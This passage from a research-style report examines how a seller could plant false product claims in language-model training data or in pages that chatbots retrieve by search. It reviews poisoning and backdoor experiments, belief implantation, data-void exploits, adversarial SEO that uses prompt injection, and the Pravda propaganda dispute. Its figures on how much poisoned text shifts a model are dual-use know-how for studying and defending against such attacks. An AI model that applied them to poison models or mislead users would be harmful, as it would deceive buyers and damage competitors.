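For the largest model at the lowest rate, that is 1.3 billion × 40 × 0.00001 = 520,000 tokens. The table converts all of Graf and colleagues' base-model results for the transcript format and sorts them by token count. The conversion and the interpretation that follows are original to this report.

| Poison tokens | Model's parameters | Poison rate | Rise in preference, in points |
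|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
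| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The effect follows the number of planted tokens fairly closely, rising almost steadily up to two or three million and then leveling off at about 20 points. Models with similar counts but very different rates gave similar results. For example, 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01% produced a rise of 9.5 points, while 284,000 at 0.001% produced 11.1. The rate predicts the effect much less well, since the same 0.001% produced rises from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The fit with the count isn't perfect, since the effect jumps from 11.2 to 16.0 points between 520,000 and 600,000 tokens.

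Another possible explanation is that clean text does dilute a planted belief, but the models trained on more clean text were also larger, and their size made up for the dilution. Larger models tend to learn more from each example. Testing this would require training models of the same size on different amounts of clean text. The two explanations have much the same implications for an attacker as long as developers enlarge their models and training sets together, but many developers now train models on far more than 40 tokens per parameter.

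If the effect depends on the number of false tokens, 520,000 tokens (around 390,000 words, or a few long novels) might shift a large base model by about 11 points. If it depends on their share of the training data, an attacker would need nearly 300 times as much, since 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token training set is 150 million tokens. Placing even the smaller amount through other people's websites would take about 10,400 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. At their inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages instead of 190,000. Post-training also removed most of the 11-point shift.

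### Text that contradicts the falsehood

The effect of planted documents depends on more than their number. Accurate reviews of the B40 probably help counter a false claim about the printer, but recipes and football reports probably do little, however many the training set contains. If so, the rate that matters is the planted share of the text about the B40, rather than of the whole training set.

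In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) took finished models with between 500 million and 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on text about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Each fact had a true version (the cheetah) and a false one (the tiger), written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia articles. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

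These runs also allow a rough comparison between similar amounts of false text. When the models trained only on false text, their preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps. The run with 10% false text lasted 12,000 steps, so it contained about 1,200 steps' worth of false text, but it also contained nine times as much true text on the same facts, and few answers changed. *Layer of Truth* doesn't make this comparison, and it is imprecise because a visible shift is less than a complete change and the size of each adjustment varied over the run. Still, it suggests that true statements about a subject offset false ones in a way that unrelated text does not.

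Churina and colleagues also found that a model's preference between the true and the false answer often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. If planted text in ordinary pretraining works like this, Arden's first few hundred pages might have no visible effect, and a few hundred more might change the answer. Graf and colleagues' figures rise smoothly, but they are averages over many questions, which could hide sudden changes on individual ones.

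The amount of text behind these shifts was small. Churina and colleagues say 1,000 steps is about 100,000 tokens, but the settings in their appendix allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, or about a million in total. Even a million is only about 20,000 tokens for each of the 52 facts. However, the models trained on nothing but these facts, just after finishing their normal training. Conditions are much less favourable for a page planted in pretraining data.

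It is unclear whether a famous product is harder to smear than an obscure one. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact appears in pretraining data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, so a model should recall the reputation of a well-known car more reliably than that of the B40. But Churina and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with common, concrete facts shifting more than specialised ones. Their 52 facts are too few to settle the matter, and none concerned brands.

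False training text can change a model's answers even about well-known facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. The models then favoured the false capital on at least 95.8% of direct questions. With 500 statements, two of the smaller models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. All of the added statements about a country's capital were false, so the only contrary evidence was what the models had learned before.

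True statements may have an advantage over false ones that are equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers to the same question tend to prefer the correct one. Some of this preference may come from the way researchers measure it. Suppose half of the training answers to a question are right and the other half are split evenly among five different mistakes. A model that simply copied these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 50% and each mistake 10%, so the right answer would win any comparison with a single mistake. Ordinary errors are often spread out like this, but a company can repeat a single false claim, so Brill shouldn't count on this advantage.

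Adding clean text doesn't always weaken the effect of planted text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one that has been obsolete since the nineteenth century. Afterwards, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael's other questions had a nineteenth-century character. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another. The clean examples seem to have tied the old-fashioned style to the name Michael instead of to questions about birds. The effect still depended on the number of planted examples, and it nearly vanished when the researchers used 100 instead of 600.

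So even for backdoors, neither the count nor the rate of false documents fully determines the effect. The result probably doesn't help Arden, though. Clarke and colleagues found in a related experiment that the effect disappeared when they removed the trigger. The closest thing to a trigger in Arden's pages is the name "B40", which also appears in accurate reviews of the printer.

### The same few texts, many times over

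The experiments on brand preferences also differ from a real attack in how often they repeat the same text. Graf and colleagues had only 40 planted texts for each pair of brands. At about 50 tokens per text, each one appeared around 260 times in 520,000 tokens, and around 26,000 times at the highest poison rate. Zhang and colleagues filled 100 million tokens with 4,000 conversations, 40 for each of 100 pairs. If those conversations were about as long as Graf and colleagues' texts, each appeared around 500 times.

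Both groups tested the models with questions that weren't in the training data, so the models did more than memorise particular sentences. But the test questions compared the same two brands as the training questions, in much the same style, and most differed only in the quality being compared, such as comfort or cost. If an office manager described a small office and asked for a good printer, that question would be much less like the planted text.

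Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents were more varied. Each had a different opening and different random tokens, and they shared only the trigger. *Layer of Truth* also used many versions of each fact, in several styles. Neither experiment involved brands, so they don't show how well varied text would change a model's brand preferences.

Arden couldn't rely on repeating one text, at least on its own website, because deduplication would remove most of the copies. It would need many different texts making the same claim. A model might learn the claim more thoroughly from varied text than from repetition, or Arden might need more text, since each version would appear only once.

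## How would the falsehood show up in the model's answers?

Most of the experiments on planted beliefs used a direct probe, which asks a model about a claim outright or compares the probabilities it assigns to the true and false versions. People who want a printer rarely ask about a claim so directly. They ask for a comparison, a shortlist or background on a company, or they let an AI agent place the order. If a model learned Arden's claim about the B40, the claim could affect all of these, as in the invented examples below.

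| Form | What the user asks for | What the chatbot or agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | How reliable is the B40? | Answers that three in ten break down within a year |
| Tilted comparison | The B40 or Arden's equivalent? | Finds them equal on price and speed, then picks Arden's for reliability |
| Missing recommendation | Five good printers for a small office | Lists five printers, none of them Brill's |
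| Damaging story without its details | Some background on Brill | Mentions that Brill has struggled with early failures, without a figure or a source |
| Worse decision by an agent | Replace our printers for under £2,000 | Rules out the B40, the best fit, and orders something worse |

Brill could check the false statement against its repair records. The other forms give Brill much less to check, and an office manager who doesn't see the B40 on a shortlist won't know that anything is missing.

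### Which claims models accept

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly fine-tuning can implant a false claim in a model. They were studying a possible safety tool, because a developer might want to control what a model treats as true, but their method resembles a very large version of Arden's plan. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true and had an AI model turn it into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, totaling about 20 million tokens. Then they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot model from Meta, on the result, usually one claim at a time.

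The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were invented events from before that date, such as a golfer's refusal to join the LIV Golf tour. Some were plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Egregious claims, which contradict basic knowledge, were the hardest to plant. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

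To see whether the claims generalised, the researchers set tasks in which a claim mattered but the question didn't mention it. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked the model trained on it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second AI model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version. Except for egregious claims, the trained models usually relied on the falsehood in practical tasks such as the oven code, and it also affected their answers to the more indirect questions.

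A model that had learned Arden's claim in this way might include too much for repairs when estimating the yearly cost of running ten B40s. The office manager would see a high total but no explicit claim against the B40.

These indirect effects depended on the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer different prompts to write the same number of documents, 40,000, the claim influenced answers to indirect questions much less, though answers to direct questions hardly changed. The experiments on brand preferences repeated a few dozen texts per pair of brands, so they may understate how far a falsehood can spread into other answers.

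### How firmly they hold them

The researchers then told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second AI model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models often gave up egregious claims, but they mostly kept to the others and often argued back with details from the planted documents. Extra reasoning didn't help much either. In one case, a model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

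Models that had only read a claim in their prompt were much easier to talk out of it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap even for models specially trained to accept facts from a prompt. So if the office manager argued with the chatbot about the B40, the chatbot would probably stick to a falsehood from training longer than one from a web page it had just retrieved.

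Slocum and colleagues found that evidence weakened a trained model's belief in the false claim more than argument did. The belief dropped substantially when they gave the model what looked like a web search result with a detailed, correct account. However, a detailed false account had a similarly strong effect on a model that had never learned the falsehood, so the models seem to follow whatever authoritative text they are given. Asking "are you sure?" about the B40 would probably achieve little, but pasting in an independent reliability test might change the answer.

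Warnings on the training documents made little difference. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could recognise a labelled document as false when asked about it, but they still learned from it. Documents also worked about equally well whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

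This could be a problem for anyone who tries to debunk Arden's figures in public, since an article that repeats them at length might help spread them to models. Slocum and colleagues didn't test that. Everything below the notice in their documents supported the false claim, whereas a good rebuttal argues against it throughout.

A made-up failure rate for an office printer is probably among the easier claims to plant. The best predictor of success in the experiment was the probability the model gave the false answer before training, and because printers do break down, a model may already give such a claim a fairly high probability.

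In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that described cheating on training tasks as acceptable, hoping that models that later learned to cheat wouldn't misbehave in other ways. The models spoke of cheating more favourably but still misbehaved in other ways. Jose and Stastny concluded that planted documents steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but are less effective when they have to override an old one. The maker of a famous printer therefore has some protection, because Arden would have to override the model's existing association for that printer, whereas it would only have to add one for an obscure printer.

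Planted text seems to make a model's answers false without making them less clear. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, correct answers turned into false ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% at every level of false text. The models could also justify the falsehoods. One that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium explained that helium has four protons. A chatbot could similarly invent a reason for the B40's failures that Arden never wrote about, such as a weak paper feed. With more training on false text, though, the explanations in the experiment broke down into fragments and repetition.

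The two experiments differ on whether a falsehood carries over into other languages. Slocum and colleagues trained on English documents and found the claims equally strong in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Churina and colleagues' models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, but more of their errors were unclear answers rather than the planted one. Churina and colleagues used smaller models and less varied training text, which might explain the difference.

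Model size doesn't seem to protect against any of this. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training on models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones held the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The bigger doubt is whether Arden's text would be enough to implant a claim. The models in the experiment read millions of tokens about a single claim after post-training, while Arden's text would be a tiny part of pretraining and its effect would then have to survive post-training. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves once it has absorbed a claim, but gives little idea of how often that would happen.

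### Comparisons and missing recommendations

A model needs only a slight preference for one product to tilt a comparison. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had even a small advantage, it usually won. The researchers estimated that a customer rating 0.075 stars higher would be enough for it to win half the time.

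Nobody had planted anything in these models, and a preference for familiar names is different from a smear. If a planted preference works the same way, it would matter most when two printers look alike and the user supplies no figures. A price or a star rating in the question could outweigh it. Such details may not help the B40 much, because Arden lied about its failure rate, which an ordinary list of specifications doesn't include.

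A missing recommendation is harder to interpret, because models often leave out good products. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models often omitted large, established brands when a question named only the type of product. More specific questions showed that the models had information about these brands, and some of the brands appeared once the user described what they needed. A shortlist without the B40 is therefore very weak evidence of planted text.

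Popularity is another ordinary explanation. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers from three AI search services to Italian shopping questions. The most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval* found very little evidence of bias toward popular brands, so the strength of the bias may depend on the products and the market.

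The imbalance that Monaco and colleagues found was present with web search off, and turning search on didn't remove it. This is possibly because a model writes its first search query before it gets any results, and can include brands from its training data. If planted text had weakened a model's association between Brill and good printers, the model might search for other brands and never reach the pages that would correct the error. Nobody has tested this with planted text.

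Arden's pages might even make a chatbot mention the B40 more often. After training on a false claim about a drug, some of Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned the drug in answers to loosely related questions about health policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made this less common. Since nearly all pretraining data is about other things, a chatbot probably wouldn't bring up the B40 unprompted, but it might mention the B40 as a warning in a conversation about printers.

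### The story without its details

Tian and Rizoiu tested what a model retains from a false news story about Australia's bushfires. In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

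The researchers trained a small model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens in that round of training. For comparison, they trained the same model on corrected versions of the posts and, separately, on neutral text. They trained each version three times and asked every resulting model 12 open questions, such as a request for a short news brief, for a total of 36 answers per version.

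The false claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from models trained on the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 questions didn't mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The three training runs on the false posts produced two, five and eight false answers out of 12, so the average is only a rough guide.

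Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people. Anyone who searched the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the accusation separately. They rewrote the passages to give either the correct number of people, 24, or the inflated one, 183, and to say that these people were either arrested for arson or charged over alleged deliberate fires. Passages that mentioned arrests produced false accounts of arrests in 58% of answers with the correct number and 67% with the inflated one. Passages that mentioned charges never produced such accounts, even with the inflated number. So the false accusation didn't depend on the false number, and a model could learn either one alone.

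Suppose a chatbot doesn't retain Arden's "three in ten" figure and answers only that the B40 has a history of early failures. Brill could disprove the figure with its repair records, but a vague remark about a history is much harder to disprove. The remark is also harder to connect to Arden's pages because it no longer matches their wording. And it may do Brill nearly as much harm, since the office manager probably didn't need the exact percentage.

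A false number can also affect decisions after a model stops repeating it, if the model gives a similar number instead. The researchers asked the models at two points in training how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. Between these points, the original false answer of 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 because the models mostly switched to other large numbers, such as 133. Similarly, an office that excludes any printer with a failure rate above 10% would reject the B40 whether the chatbot put the rate at 30% or 20%.

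However, these models were generally bad with numbers. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong results out of 96, and models that had read the corrected posts often said that police had charged 14 people instead of 24. A large commercial model might remember Arden's exact figure as well as the accusation, which would give Brill something to check. The case covers only one story and one small model. Supplying the facts helped, as it did in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. When the question explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers mentioned arson arrests.

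### Decisions that rely on the model

Before an agent buys a printer, it may ask a model a series of questions and combine the answers. Tian and Rizoiu studied a simple version of this with a game about capital cities, using the eight models they had trained on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. The training data included 1,000 false statements per country and, for at least the two smallest models, 465 true ones.

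In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program has no geographic data of its own. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the program can pick the false card over the true one only if at least two or three of those four answers fit the false card. The researchers compared each model with a matched control, here the same model trained on true statements in place of the 1,000 false ones.

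| Model (size in billions of parameters) | False answer won direct probe | False card chosen, control | False card chosen, false training | True card chosen, control | True card chosen, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
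| Llama 3.1 (8) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear (48) | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Although the false capital won nearly every direct probe, the program chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the controls. This is partly because the program can correct for a single wrong answer, but the effect was already weaker in the individual answers. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on the truth.

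The models may have learned a sentence about Berlin without connecting it to much else. The researchers used only five sentence patterns for the capitals, at least with the two smallest models. Slocum and colleagues used far more varied documents, and their models did use the false claims in practical tasks. The gap between a model's answers and its decisions might therefore be smaller when the training data presents a falsehood in many forms.

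False training also caused mistakes that had no obvious connection to the falsehood. With Gemma, the program picked the true card 26.4 points less often, but the false card only 10.3 points more often. Most of the extra errors were cards for other cities, because a mixture of answers, some fitting Paris and some fitting Berlin, can lead the program to a third card. Similarly, an agent might reject the B40 but not buy Arden's printer either. Brill would lose the sale without Arden gaining one, and nobody could tell from the purchase that Arden was the cause.

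A model could also answer a direct probe correctly and still make a bad decision. With only 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in just under half of cases. Yet those cases included 26 of the 63 games in which false training had switched the smallest model's choice from the true card to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the next smallest. By comparison, two models trained only on the truth differed in this way in an average of 3 and 1.5 games at those sizes, respectively. The smallest model's preference for the true capital had almost disappeared in these cases, but it would still have passed a test that records only the favoured answer. Brill could likewise ask a chatbot whether the B40 is reliable, get a fair answer, and still lose orders from agents that use the same model.

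An agent that writes out its reasoning may also bring up a falsehood that a direct answer would leave out. Tian and Rizoiu asked one model for the currency used in Chile's capital. It correctly said the Chilean peso when it gave only the answer, but when it had to name the capital first, it said Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions to three models of this size, naming the capital first led to an answer that fitted the false city 63 times, compared with once when the models gave only the answer. Only four of the questions passed all of the researchers' checks, so the results show that this can happen but reveal little about how often.

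The program in the game is much simpler than a real agent, which could look up reviews or notice an odd answer. The training was also extreme, with false statements making up about 35% of the tokens for the two smallest models. Even the largest of the eight models uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters at a time. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many sales Brill would lose. But the mismatch between direct answers and decisions appeared in all eight models and is more likely to carry over to real use.

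### Training on the truth afterwards

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair some of the models. Simply continuing the training without the false statements didn't work. In one experiment, the models' answers began with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 afterwards. The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

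Training on the correct facts fixed the direct answers, but its effect on decisions depended on how the falsehood had entered the training data. In one experiment, researchers replaced every true statement about a set of capitals with a false one. After correction, the models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing among eight. The same models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the correction, and models that had never read the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

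The program chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the corrected models hadn't gone back to the falsehood. But their yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, because they favored "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct. A developer who retested only the direct question would have concluded that the repair had worked.

In the other experiment, the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. Correction brought the direct answers to 98.8% correct, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The repaired models did worse than the controls in some runs and better in others. This experiment is closer to Brill's situation, because Arden can add false pages to the web but can't remove the accurate reviews. Both results come from three runs of one small model. The researchers also tried to correct a Llama and a Gemma model, but the extra training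 made their decisions worse even when they had never read anything false, so it's unclear whether larger models would recover better.

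## How is this different from planting pages for a chatbot to find by search?

Arden doesn't need a model to learn its claim in training if a chatbot can find the page by search. Both methods can produce the same answer, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Found by search | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Time until answers change | Hours to weeks | Usually months, until a developer releases a model trained on newer text |
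| How long the effect lasts | As long as searches keep returning the page | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Amount of false text | Sometimes a single page | Unknown for commercial models, but probably far more |
| Answers affected | Those for which the system searches and uses the page | Potentially any answer on the subject, with or without search |
| Remedy | Remove the page, or publish better ones | Correct, retrain or replace the model |

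Arden would find out much sooner whether the search route had worked, because it could ask a chatbot about the B40 the next day. To test the training route, it would have to wait for a new model. If the claim didn't appear in that model's answers, Arden couldn't tell whether a crawler had missed the page, a filter had removed it, there had been too little false text, or post-training had erased the effect.

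Slocum and colleagues' experiment suggested that it is also easier to persuade a chatbot to drop a falsehood it found by search than one it learned in training. But one page in a search index can affect several companies' chatbots at once, including those whose models finished training before the page existed.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed how quickly planting pages for search can work. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he had received a tip that people were changing chatbots' answers simply by publishing articles on their own websites. He tested this by publishing an article on his personal site called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited the results of an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first.

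Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that a man spent 20 minutes writing an article falsely claiming he was a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Training and releasing a commercial model takes longer than a day, so the chatbots must have found the article by search.

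Germain had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show practically no searches for the topic. The topic was a data void, a subject on which people have published so little that a few pages can dominate the answer.

### Fifty-six data voids

One journalist's stunt can't show how often this works. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version, publishing one web page about each of 56 invented subjects. Some pages added a false detail to a real event, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Others introduced a made-up term, gave an outdated term a new meaning, renamed a familiar concept or supported an invented conspiracy theory.

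The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject. They worded each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the page's invented content or linked to the page. Of the 504 attacks, 156 (31%) succeeded, and in 144 of those the answer did both.

Success depended heavily on where the page was. The table gives the share of successful attacks for each kind of site.

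| System | Established site | New site, indexed by Google | New site, left for search engines to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

Google indexed the pages in the first two groups within 48 hours. The researchers took their measurements 25 days after publication, when the answers had become fairly stable from day to day. They spent $1,080 on the whole study.

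False details about real events were the most successful kind of falsehood and conspiracy theories the least, perhaps because loaded questions make the systems more cautious. Results also varied widely between similar subjects. A fictional hair tool said to cure headaches and to have launched at a real electronics show appeared in eight of nine answers, while a fictional spice at a real food fair appeared in none. Using writing features that earlier GEO research had recommended made no detectable difference.

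Users could do little to protect themselves. Sceptical questions lowered the success rate only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. They prompted more warnings, but overall only 40 of the 149 answers that used a page's content expressed any doubt about it.

Arden shouldn't expect a 31% success rate. The questions in the study named the invented subject, because Guerra and colleagues assumed somebody had already told the user about it. An office manager who asks for a good printer doesn't mention Arden's claim, and many other pages answer that question. The risk is greater if an Arden salesperson says B40s keep breaking down and the office manager asks a chatbot whether that's true. Arden's page might then be the only one that discusses the supposed fault. The researchers did not test subjects with good existing coverage, so the size of the difference is unknown.

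### One page can do both

Arden can use both routes with one page, since a crawler gathering training text can save the same page that a search engine indexes. Guerra and colleagues saw crawlers associated with AI companies reach the pages on their established site about ten days after publication. Some crawlers of this kind fetch pages for search and others collect text for training, so a visit alone doesn't show how a company will use the page.

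The researchers took all their pages down after the experiment. Chatbots can no longer find the pages by search, but taking them down didn't delete any copies that crawlers had already saved. A model trained on one of those copies could still repeat a claim from it a year later.

People can also carry a falsehood from search into training by repeating it. If an office manager posts the chatbot's advice about the B40 on a forum, a later crawl may collect Arden's claim from a page that Arden never wrote. Publicity can counteract this. Many of the pages that now mention Germain's hot-dog title explain that he invented it, so a future model may learn that the title was a hoax.

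A planted page that reaches a chatbot through search may not make it into training data, and vice versa. A search engine ranks pages against a particular question, and in the data-void study the choice of site had a large effect. Olmo 3's training-data filters had no question to compare pages with and mostly judged the text itself.

### Why every seller is tempted

Researchers began studying how sellers manipulate AI search before most AI search products were popular. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) published pages about invented products and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one. Most of the manipulated pages contained instructions addressed to the AI system (prompt injection), so they weren't planted documents in the usual sense, but the commercial motive was the same. When an invented camera competed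 with real ones from brands such as Nikon, manipulation raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

Nestaas and colleagues also noted that a seller in ordinary search had no clear way to push a competitor's page down the rankings except by getting links to it removed. A chatbot, however, combines several pages into one answer, so a claim on Arden's page can affect what the chatbot says about Brill's.

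They then had four products compete and varied how many of the sellers cheated. The result was a form of the prisoner's dilemma. An honest seller could get more recommendations by cheating, however many others already were. But when all four cheated, each got fewer recommendations than when nobody did, partly because Claude 3 Opus often refused to choose among several manipulated pages.

Brill might therefore answer Arden's page with an equally unfair one about Arden's printers, and both companies could end up with fewer recommendations. Sellers are probably less tempted to do this with training data, because they have to pay for the false text now and may wait a year for any benefit.

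These experiments are old, and their conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers usually told the systems to search the researchers' own website, so the manipulated pages didn't have to compete for a place in the results. Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft began building extra protection.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

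The best-known argument about planted text and chatbots concerns propaganda rather than products. The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The German broadcaster DW cites an estimate of about 1,000 visitors a month for some of these sites, compared with more than 14.4 million monthly visits to the website of the Russian state channel RT. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network was really aimed at AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

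In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard had asked the chatbots about 15 false claims from the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of responses, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22% (Militarnyi, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

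The audit's 33% figure doesn't separate the effects of training data from those of search, though a link to a Pravda article is a sign of search. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about the chatbots' "retrieved data" and about flooding both search results and web crawlers. Some readers still took the audit as evidence that the network had poisoned training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, describes Pravda's content as part of the training data of major chatbots.

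Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged NewsGuard's audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review in 2025. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. For their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, working from Manchester and Bern and repeating each question, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

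All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had hardly covered, rather than from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argued that data voids explained this better than grooming, because successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

This is good evidence about search but much weaker evidence about training. A model could repeat a claim it learned from Pravda text without linking to Pravda, so counting links can't rule out that it learned the claim in training. Alyukov and colleagues report no test with search switched off. Data voids and deliberate seeding can also occur together, since somebody can fill a void on purpose. The researchers accept this but doubt that it happened here, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media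 have covered the subject.

Later checks have mostly found little of Pravda in chatbots' sources:

- In a later audit, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time. This includes non-answers, so the comparable figure for the first audit is about 52%.
- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network.
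- The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named Pravda as a source in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The network's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

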